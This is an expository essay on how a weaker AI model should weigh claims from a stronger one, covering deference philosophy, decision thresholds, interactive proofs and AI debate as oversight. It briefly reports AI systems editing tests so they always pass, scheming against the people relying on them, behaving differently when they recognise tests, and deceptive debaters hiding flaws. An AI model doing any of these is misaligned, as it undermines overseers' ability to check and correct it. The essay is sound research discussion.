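Kawada and Kellis also measured how a proposed answer affected accuracy. On arithmetic problems that a model almost never solved unaided, showing it a wrong answer close to the right one raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. The near miss evidently made nearby numbers more likely, including the correct one. On problems that models usually solved unaided, the same kind of wrong answer cut their success rate from 76% to 22%. Even on problems they had always solved, it fell to 41%.

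Whether to consult a source therefore depends on the receiver as well as the source. Let *G* be the receiver's accuracy on its own, *P*⁺ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and *P*⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting a source of reliability *r* gives an accuracy of *r* *P*⁺ + (1 − *r*) *P*⁻. If correct suggestions help more than wrong ones, this beats *G* when

*r* > (*G* − *P*⁻) / (*P*⁺ − *P*⁻).

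Suppose a correct suggestion would have raised the models' success rate to 95% on the problems they solved 76% of the time. The source would then have to be right about 74% of the time to be worth consulting. On the problems they almost never solved, *G* is below *P*⁻, so the threshold is negative and even a source that was always slightly wrong would help. For all nine models, the threshold varied so much with the difficulty of the problem that neither always consulting a source nor never consulting one was the best rule.

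If a developer has to choose between always consulting the source and never consulting it, always consulting it does better. For a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave near misses, Kawada and Kellis estimated that always consulting it would lower accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when it helped. Never consulting it would lower accuracy by 18 to 35 points. The estimate assumes that the problems are spread evenly over the range where the model is sometimes right, and that the source's errors are honest.

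A receiver that updated perfectly would not have this problem. If it had accurate estimates of the source's reliability, it could never expect to lose accuracy by listening, because it could always disregard what it heard. The harm to strong receivers therefore comes from how they update. A model that doesn't account for its earlier confidence can lose more accuracy when it was confident and right.

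### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

Another of Kawada and Kellis's results is more troubling for anyone who hopes a weak receiver can protect itself by checking. They gave the models logic problems that required setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one only means going through the list. When a proposed solution broke at least one condition, the models still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time.

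The models could mostly tell that these solutions were wrong. When asked in a separate trial to judge them, with room to work through them, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90%. A model that calls everything invalid would also score well on that test, but the same eleven scored between 67% and 100% when asked about single conditions, some satisfied and some not, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a model still adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it had itself rejected. Qwen3-32B, for example, rejected every faulty solution when asked to check it but used every one when asked to solve the problem.

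This may be partly because the models hardly ever checked answers unless asked to. In the physics and biology problems, where the same pattern appeared, ten of the twelve models typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) available for working out an answer. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply tersely, 45% when it worked briefly and 21% when it worked at length. Current models that reason by default may be closer to 21%.

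There is also some evidence that a model can internally register that a claim is bad without using that information in its answers. A simple classifier could read from the internal activity of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a proposed number passed a quick check on its last digit. Artificially strengthening that signal changed Gemma's answers but not Llama's. So a developer who has shown that a model can spot a bad claim still has to show that spotting it changes what the model does.

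### From belief to action

The harm a mistake would do affects how the receiver should act, but not the probability that the clock is at fault. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* makes this point about courts, which demand much stronger proof before a death sentence than before a few months in prison.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, turns the idea into a rule for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. For each action, the operator lists what it would cost if the instruction were clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The same rule suits a receiver that can act on a claim or check it first. If *L* is the cost of acting on a false claim, *c* the cost of checking a false claim and *k* the cost of checking a true one, the receiver should act without checking when its belief exceeds

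(*L* − *c*) / ((*L* − *c*) + *k*).

Derner assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about an unsafe one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should go ahead only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. The robot should refuse outright when that probability is below 40%, because asking also carries a penalty.

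In the failing test example, suppose a check carries a loss of 1 whether or not the clock is at fault. On a spare machine, resetting the clock by mistake might carry a loss of 3, so the threshold is about 0.67. The receiver should then reset the clock if its belief is 0.87 or 0.75, and check if it is 0.50. On a server that handles payments, a mistaken reset might carry a loss of 20, which raises the threshold to 0.95. The receiver should then check in all three cases, even when it has no doubt about the source's honesty.

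Asking again is worthwhile only if the reply could change what the receiver does. If the source that might be protecting its own code repeats that the clock is wrong, the receiver learns almost nothing, because that source would probably repeat its claim even if the clock were right. But if a second source that is independent, honest and equally reliable also says the clock is wrong, the receiver's belief that it is wrong rises from 0.50 to 0.96, just enough to justify resetting the clock on the payments server.

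To follow such a rule, a receiver needs a graded probability. Derner tried estimating one from a vote among ten answers by the same model, but the votes were often unanimous. All unanimous votes gave the same confidence, and in two of the six model set-ups that confidence was below the threshold for acting, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Adding the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed this. The new system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. On household tasks, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods in the main comparison.

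A receiver that is told how bad each mistake would be may still not decide well. Derner cites studies in which this information barely changed how often models declined to answer, or moved them in the right direction but not nearly far enough. A developer can test a particular receiver by asking for its probability and its decision together, as *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does with a choice between acting and holding back under stated rewards. If the decision doesn't fit the probability, the developer can take only the probability from the model and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

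## Should the stronger system's word replace its own reasons?

A receiver that uses Bayes' rule combines the source's word with its own view. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the source is clearly better placed to judge. They defend *preemption*, the view that an authority's word should replace the hearer's own reasons on the question. Their opponents hold the *total evidence view*, that a hearer should weigh an authority's word together with everything else she knows.

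### The case for preemption

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed preemption as an account of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, and doesn't weigh that requirement against her hurry. Zagzebski extended the account to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, which she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She argues that an authority's belief gives the hearer a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces the hearer's other relevant reasons rather than adding to them. The hearer still has those other reasons but doesn't use them. She may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the 2012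 book notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz, and Lackey (2018) calls it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose you are wrong more often than the authority on some range of questions. You make up your own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight where you disagree. This will only sometimes change your mind. You make mistakes at the authority's rate when you follow it, but at your own, higher rate when you don't. You therefore become as accurate as the authority only if you follow it every time.

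In the earlier yes-or-no example, the receiver is right 60% of the time, the source is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the receiver keeps its own answer in a random quarter of their disagreements instead of always deferring, its accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

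A hearer's own reasoning may also have the same fault that made her need help. Lackey, who rejects preemption, gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If that person weighs the colleague's judgment against her own beliefs, the weighing may be sexist too. Similarly, a small model that handles time zones incorrectly will make the same mistake when it assesses a larger model's explanation of the server's clock.

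### When the receiver can spot some of the source's errors

Raz's argument assumes, as he himself states, that no other relevant information is available. Lackey points out that without this condition, there are better policies than always following the authority, such as following it except when you are certain it is wrong.

How good would the receiver have to be at spotting errors? Take yes-or-no questions again, and let the source be right with probability *r*. The receiver rejects a share *h* of the source's wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, and gives the opposite answer whenever it rejects one. Its accuracy is then

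*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*h*,

which is higher than *r* when

*h* / *f* > *r* / (1 − *r*).

With a source that is right 90% of the time, the receiver does better than accepting every answer only if it is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, its accuracy rises to 92.1%. If it rejects 5% of the right ones instead, its accuracy falls to 88.5%.

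The required ratio rises steeply as the source improves. For a source that is right 99% of the time, it is 99 to 1. The receiver that rejected 30% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones would now lower its accuracy from 99% to 98.3%. The requirement is stricter still on questions with many possible answers, because knowing that the source is wrong doesn't tell the receiver which answer is right. So Lackey is right that the argument has a gap, but a weak receiver facing a very strong source may seldom be able to use it. Her exception for certainty is safe only if the receiver is almost never both certain and wrong.

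The receiver must also act on the errors it notices. Kawada and Kellis's models adopted faulty solutions that they had already rejected, so their ability to spot the errors did not help them.

Lackey also objects that Raz's argument doesn't support preemption even where always following the authority is best. A hearer could keep considering all her own reasons but give the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them every time, and her track record would be the same. But a hearer who has ignored all other evidence, and passed up chances to gather more, has very little to fall back on if she later stops trusting the authority. An AI receiver can easily avoid this by recording its own answer, and its grounds for it, before it reads the source's.

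### What the source has already taken into account

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers what I think is a better argument for preemption than Raz's.

 An expert has usually considered whatever evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it better. A layperson who adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict will therefore count it twice or weigh it badly, and either way she will move from a better judgment towards a worse one. Grundmann attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that:

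- she has evidence the expert lacks;
- the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field;
- the same evidence would support several equally rational answers.

The condition about evidence matters most for AI systems. Suppose a source reports that it is 70% confident that the server's clock is at fault. The receiver has seen a log line that is four times as likely to appear if the clock is fine as if it is at fault. If the source hasn't seen that line, the receiver should combine it with the source's report, which gives about 37% confidence that the clock is at fault. If the source has seen the line and allowed for it properly, the 70% already includes it, and lowering the figure to 37% would count the line twice.

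Total evidence theorists can accept both answers. A receiver that takes everything into account, including what the source has seen, will end up at 70% in one case and 37% in the other. Preemption then looks like a special case of the total evidence view, in which the receiver's own reasons add nothing to the source's testimony. People often find it hard to know whether they are in that special case, but an AI receiver can check which files and messages it sent, or send the missing log line and ask again.

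The two sides still disagree about claims that seem absurd. Zagzebski allows that if a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that this is just weighing the doctor's word against your other evidence. Grundmann agrees with her that a preemptionist can't reject the doctor's authority this way, because once the doctor's word has disabled your reasons, you can't use them against the doctor. For example, if someone trustworthy tells you that a red lamp is lighting some objects, how red they look is no evidence against what you were told.

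Grundmann accepts the consequence that a layperson sometimes has to believe an expert's outrageous claim, since some outrageous claims are true. For example, if a rope lying tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it could sit 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess almost nothing. A much stronger model will probably tell a weaker one many true things that sound wrong. The layperson may still reject a claim on grounds from outside the expert's field, for instance because other experts disagree.

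It seems better for an AI receiver to treat the absurdity as some evidence against the claim, and to ask how often absurd-sounding claims from this source have turned out true. Preemption also works badly when the source is insincere. Lackey's later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a problem of this kind. Grundmann's argument assumes that the expert is sincerely reporting their best judgment. If the expert is lying, the receiver has set aside evidence that might have exposed the lie.

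In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger argues that preemption gives problematic results when the hearer and the authority already hold the same belief, perhaps for the same reasons. If a small model has correctly traced a fault to the clock and a larger one agrees, it is odd to require the small model to stop relying on its own diagnosis.

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose word is evidence, much as jurors treat expert witnesses. She thinks this also makes good experts easier to find, because a novice can tell who explains things clearly and answers questions well. That part of her proposal suits language models poorly, because Pradhan and Goley found that a competent-sounding explanation can sway them even when it is wrong.

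### A rule for people who consult AI

Benjamin Lange applies this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He calls an AI system an *artificial epistemic authority* if it is reliably better placed than its user in some field. *AI preemptionism* is his term for the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. His user is a person, so each objection needs to be reconsidered when the user is a weaker model.

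One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. A person impressed by an AI's record may assume that it has already considered her reasons, even though it may not know everything she knows. A weaker system with a log of what it sent to the stronger one can check the log instead of assuming this. But it may still trust too much, as models did when a note attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source".

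Lange also worries about entrenchment. People raised to trust a misguided authority struggle to reassess it because it shaped the beliefs they would judge it by. He thinks AI makes this worse because it lacks the hesitation and accessible reasoning that can expose a bad human expert. That point applies better to an image classifier than to a language model, which can visibly hedge and contradict itself. But if the stronger system's output helped train the weaker one, the weaker system is already entrenched before it first consults the stronger one.

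The remaining objection is that preemption separates people from the reasons for their beliefs. A doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis gives up her own medical reasoning and gets none in return. Lange adds that experts who keep doing this may lose their skills. A deployed model whose weights stay fixed doesn't lose skills by deferring, though it might if its developer later trained it on conversations in which it had deferred. Lange also argues that total evidence gives humans a reason to stay in control, but this argument doesn't apply to a weaker AI, because its oversight is not human oversight.

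In place of preemption, Lange proposes that the user defer by default, but withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the AI;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

A weaker model could use this list almost unchanged. But the rule only separates deferring from not deferring, even though Lange describes the AI's output as one reason among others. It doesn't specify how much the model should adjust its view when, say, the evidence of bias is slight. A model that can work with probabilities should give the source less weight in the four situations, by an amount that depends on how serious they are.

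### Trusting a source that is unsure of itself

When a source reports a probability, complete deference has a simple mathematical form. If π is the receiver's probability and *P* is the source's, then for any claim *A*,

π(*A* | *P*(*A*) = *t*) = *t*.

A source is an *expert function* for a receiver if the receiver adopts the source's confidence. For example, when the receiver learns that the source is 70% confident, it becomes 70% confident. The idea goes back to Haim Gaifman (1988), and Adam Elga has since examined where it fails. Philosophers call principles of this form *Reflection*.

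*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails when the source is *modest*, meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose the receiver learns all of the source's probabilities and so is certain what they are. A modest source is not certain what they are, and Reflection requires the receiver to copy that uncertainty along with the source's other probabilities, so the receiver would have to be both certain and uncertain of the same thing.

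In a variation on one of their examples, either the clock or a bug caused the failure, and the receiver gives each a probability of 50%. If the clock caused it, the source will be 90% confident that the clock did. If the bug caused it, the source will be 80% confident that the bug did. The source knows this pattern but can't tell what its own probabilities are, which is a realistic limitation for a language model. A receiver that learns that the source is 90% confident in the clock can work out that the clock is certainly to blame, whereas following Reflection would leave the receiver only 90% confident.

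Some philosophers have proposed *New Reflection*, under which the receiver adopts the probabilities the source would have if it also learned what its own probabilities were. This removes the contradiction but still permits deference to unreliable sources. For example, a source that is always 80% confident in the wrong cause could work out the truth if it learned its own probabilities, so a receiver can satisfy New Reflection with respect to it. But anyone who let this source place their bets would lose every time.

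Dorst and colleagues propose *total trust* instead. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

E(*X* | the source's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E is the receiver's own expectation. Applied to a single claim, this means that on learning that the source is at least 80% confident, the receiver should be at least 80% confident. The modest source with the 90% and 80% figures passes. The reversed source fails, because learning that it is at least 80% confident in the clock should lower the receiver's belief in the clock to zero.

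"Deference Done Better" proves that a receiver totally trusts a source exactly when it would prefer to make any decision using the source's probabilities instead of its own. This is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than the receiver's on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Total trust can be limited to certain questions. For example, you might let a weather forecaster's probabilities govern any decision that depends on tomorrow's weather, but not a decision about whether to throw out old food.

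Total trust involves comparing the source's probabilities only with those the receiver had before hearing them, so it doesn't support preemption. The receiver does better still by learning the source's probabilities and updating on them. In the earlier payments server example, resetting the clock was worthwhile only above 95% confidence. The modest source was 90% confident, so it would have kept checking. The receiver that learns that the source is 90% confident becomes certain and can reset the clock at once.

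The equivalence also assumes that the decision serves the receiver's goals. Using a source's probabilities to make a decision is different from letting the source decide, since the source may have different goals or report probabilities it doesn't hold. The receiver is safer asking for a probability and weighing the possible outcomes by its own goals.

### Why a weaker reasoner can't prove a stronger one right

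In mathematics there is a strict limit on the proofs a receiver could use to show that its source is reliable and so avoid all this. Let *T* be a consistent theory of arithmetic, that is, a set of axioms and rules that never leads to a contradiction. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true", then *T* already proves *A*. If *T* could prove that conditional for every statement *A*, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

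A theory also can't show that everything a stronger theory proves is true. Let *S* contain all of *T*'s axioms and some more. *T* can show that *S* proves everything *T* proves. So if *T* could also show that everything *S* proves is true, it would have shown that everything *T* proves is true, which is impossible. A receiver that believes only what it can prove in *T* therefore can't give blanket approval to a source that reasons in *S*. It can still check a particular proof line by line if it accepts the axioms, but then it isn't deferring to the source.

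*Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, examines how an AI agent could trust a smarter successor. The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can predict in detail what a much smarter mind will do. An agent deciding whether to build such a successor therefore has to reason about it in general terms, for instance that it will act only if it has proved the action safe. The agent must then show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this unless the successor uses a weaker theory than the agent's own. Each generation would then have to use a weaker theory than the one before, which defeats the purpose of building smarter successors.

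Learned systems rarely need proof of this kind, and the limit is less strict for systems that use probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. They prove that it comes to trust its own later judgment. Roughly, on the assumption that its later probability for a statement will be above *p*, its current probability for that statement is at least about *p*. This has the same form as total trust, but the guarantee holds only in the long run and only for later stages of the same algorithm. It provides no reason to trust another company's model, which may reason differently and have other aims. A receiver still needs evidence about that model to justify trusting it.

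### Handing over nearly everything

Deference can extend well beyond single answers. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt and Stastny discuss people handing AIs virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing outside risks and deciding strategy. They name two broad requirements: the AIs must not be *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who rely on them, and they must be well-intentioned and competent on open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check.

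According to the post, the competence requirement is hard to test even with scheming mostly set aside as a separate problem. People can't check the answers on the tasks that matter most, so they have to test the AIs on other tasks and argue that the results carry over. They also have to test at a smaller scale than real use, and can't observe the consequences of the riskiest actions. The results may also mislead if an AI recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, or if someone has tampered with its training data.

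Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs needn't be perfect, only good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors do the same for theirs. They are fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, they tentatively estimate a chance of over 90% that the AIs would manage the risks, even with only about a month's lead.

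Under this plan, a weaker AI could hand over to a stronger one, because the first AIs would decide whether to build and rely on more capable ones. Both requirements apply to that decision. The weaker AI could test a successor on tasks with known answers, but it would face the same difficulty with tasks it can't check, and a more capable successor that was scheming would be harder to catch.

Redwood Research recommends that people hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than necessary, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Under the Track Record Argument, a receiver would choose the most accurate source available. But if the receiver doubts a source's sincerity, it may do better with the least capable source that can do the job.

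The idea of handing over decisions one type of task at a time also applies between AI systems. A small model could accept a larger one's diagnoses of software faults, where there is a long record, and keep checking its advice about payments. The argument from speed applies less well. People may have to hand over decisions because they can't keep up with AIs, but a small model often runs as fast as the large one it consults.

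Greenblatt and Stastny also want every generation of AIs to remain *corrigible*, meaning that the right people can still correct them and shut them down. That limits what a weaker AI may hand over to a stronger one, no matter how good its evidence is that the stronger one can be trusted. For example, a small model might be justified in believing everything a larger model tells it about a server and still have no right to give the larger model the password.

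## Can checking protect it from a source that may deceive?

A source that has been accurate in the past may still lie when it benefits from lying. For some questions, the receiver can guard against this by arranging the exchange so that a lie will almost certainly fail to convince it. Computer scientists have studied such arrangements, called *interactive proofs*, since the 1980s. A *verifier* with little computing power questions a *prover* with much more, without assuming anything about the prover's motives.

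### Twenty coin tosses

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A source can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, which the receiver then checks line by line. It is less obvious how a source could show that no relabelling works, since two graphs with 30 points have about 10³² relabellings to rule out.

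Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way in the 1980s:

1. The receiver secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the source.
3. The source names the graph that the shuffled copy came from.
4. The receiver compares this answer with the coin.

If the graphs really are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough source can always tell which. If they are the same graph with different labels, shuffled copies of one look exactly like shuffled copies of the other, so even the most powerful source can only guess the coin flip and is right half the time. Its chance of passing twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

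Suppose the receiver initially gave the claim only a 1% chance of being true, and the source does its best to pass the check whether the claim is true or false. After twenty correct answers, Bayes' rule puts the odds at more than 10,000 to 1 in favour of the claim, and the receiver never has to estimate the source's honesty. In the earlier example of the server's clock, a 20% doubt about the source's honesty meant that its word could multiply the odds by at most 5.

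However, the receiver has to keep the result of the coin flip secret. If the receiver is a language model that writes its reasoning into a log the source can read, the source could learn the result and pass every round with a false claim.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast verifier with access to random numbers can use this kind of questioning to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The result is written IP = PSPACE. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) lists some members of this class, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

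The main technique makes a false claim depend on further false claims until the receiver can check one itself. Say the source claims that a formula with *n* variables sums to *C* over all 2ⁿ ways of setting them to 0 or 1. The receiver can't add that many terms, so the source sends a polynomial *g* in the first variable alone, which is supposed to be the sum over all the others. The receiver checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *C*, picks a random number *t*, and asks the source to justify the value *g*(*t*), which is a claim of the same kind with one fewer variable. After *n* rounds no variables are left, and the receiver evaluates the formula once itself.

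If *C* is false, the source has to send a false *g* to pass the addition check. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* values, so if the receiver draws *t* from *p* possible values, the chance that the false polynomial gives the right value at *t* is at most *d*/*p*. Over the whole exchange, the chance that the receiver accepts a false *C* is at most about *nd*/*p*. With 50 variables, degree 3 and a billion values, that is at most about 150 in a billion.

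So a receiver's weakness doesn't by itself force it to trust anybody. But the theorem covers only questions stated as exact computations, and an honest prover may need enormous computing power to answer them. It doesn't cover a question like "Is the server's clock wrong?", which is about the state of a physical machine.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Computer-checked proofs are the purest case in everyday use of checking that doesn't rely on trusting the source. The source writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The receiver has to trust the axioms and the kernel, which many people have examined. If the kernel accepts the proof, the receiver can ignore who wrote it, how, and why, even if the source lies half the time.

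The receiver must still check whether the formal statement captures what it wanted to know. For example, it might ask for a proof that a payment program can never overdraw an account, and the source might prove that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero. If the statement uses Lean's natural numbers, this is true of every program, because subtraction on those numbers stops at zero (2 − 3 equals 0). The kernel would accept the proof even if the program could overdraw the account. The receiver or its developer should therefore write the statement, or at least read it closely, since a source that chooses the statement can choose one that is easy to prove.

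Tests of computer programs have the same weakness and are far more common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks graded by tests. The mostly automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the tasks. One task asked for a value for every day in a date range, including both end dates, but its test required nine values for 1 to 10 January instead of ten, so correct programs failed. The review also found 243 cases in which the tests would pass a trivial program.

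The source must also be unable to alter the check. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests to make them always pass.

### Setting two sources against each other

Most of what a receiver wants to know cannot be stated formally. Irving and his co-authors proposed *debate* for such questions. Two AI systems give answers and take turns making short statements, then a judge, who is human in their proposal, decides which system said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

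One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. She then has to split that half, and so on. After about seven splits, she is left claiming that a single number, perhaps 99, is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about a hundred splits would be enough.

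Irving and colleagues describe how the range of questions a judge can settle grows in steps. A judge working alone can settle questions it can answer quickly. If one source offers an argument, the judge can settle questions whose answers it can check quickly. If a second source may object, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an argument *x* that still convinces me after every possible reply *y*?" If the number of turns can grow with the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs with a single prover cover the same class, so in theory the second source adds no power. It does make the judge's job simpler, because the judge doesn't need secret coins or algebra and only has to settle the last small disagreement.

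In the experiment in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. But these debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's value, while debaters who argue in sentences can lie. Soon afterwards, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the questions of whether truth still has an advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

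### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of the range she had miscounted. Now suppose they debate whether a very large number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that it isn't prime. Alice says that it is, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to identify it Bob would have to find the factor, which can take far more computing power than he has. So he picks a range more or less at random, Alice divides it again, and she will probably win even though both of them know the number isn't prime.

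This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a dishonest debater may learn to make them. They propose that Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She is rewarded according to how far off Bob was, but only if she named the right direction.

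With the ten ranges, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it does. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can avoid losing to any dishonest Alice if his computing power is comparable to hers and each step has only a few subclaims. But some sound arguments lose too. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, most of them will still show this even if a tenth of all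 the studies turn out to be worthless. A chain of a hundred steps that all have to hold is unstable. Even if each step is 99% likely to hold, the chain is certain to fail if there is always exactly one wrong step.

This is the right way to err when the source may be deceptive, since the receiver will sometimes reject a true claim and seldom accept a false one. But much good mathematics and engineering consists of long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, and a stronger source is most useful there.

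An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, which bears on how far to trust such guarantees. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake. A proof checker would have rejected the old proof if someone had tried to formalise it, but no checker could confirm that the new definition describes the arguments people care about.

### Does a critic help a weak judge?

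The theory assumes ideal players, and early experiments with language models gave mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. Part of that gain probably came from the debaters quoting the text. That same year, Kenton and colleagues showed weak judges the whole problem in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains or none.

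Elasky and his co-authors worked in the second kind of setting. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its answer. In *consultancy*, a weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right. In their version of debate, a second copy of the stronger model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why before the judge decides. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it doesn't believe. They scored judges by macro-F1, an average of how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so approving everything doesn't earn a high score.

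| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

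The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own. The small gains in the bottom two rows could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which is the safer estimate.

Ability to solve the problems doesn't explain who benefited. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Elasky and his co-authors conclude that debate helps when two things are true:

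- the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones;
- the judge treats the critique as a claim to verify, and not as testimony to summarise.

Both were true of the three pairs that gained, and neither was true of the other two. In those two pairs, the judges even checked less after a critic had spoken.

Two transcripts show the difference. In the first, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given total, but it accepted totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, went through the examples in the problem and approved the program. When a critic argued that the smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, the judge worked this out for itself, made up a three-point case that neither debater had tried, and saw the program fail. In the second, a critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program gave the wrong output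 when the input was 0. The judge wrote out a table that included a special rule for 0 that the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94 to 99% of questions. Someone building a receiver could therefore use a single critique and skip the rebuttals. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help. When two independent consultants each defended their own answer, Qwen3.5-35B judged about as well as with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B judged worse.

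The critique is also worth checking, because critics make mistakes. On the programming problems, critics rejected a correct answer in 3 to 11% of all cases, often because they traced the code wrongly. More often they approved a wrong answer, usually because they had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. This is to be expected when the critic is a copy of the proposer, and a critic that makes different errors might catch more.

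The experiment covered only five pairs, and Elasky and his co-authors call their condition a well-supported hypothesis, not a law. The condition's two parts always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. Another language model sorted the verdicts into checked and unchecked, and no human reviewed its work. The condition is still plausible, and a developer can test both parts on a few hundred questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

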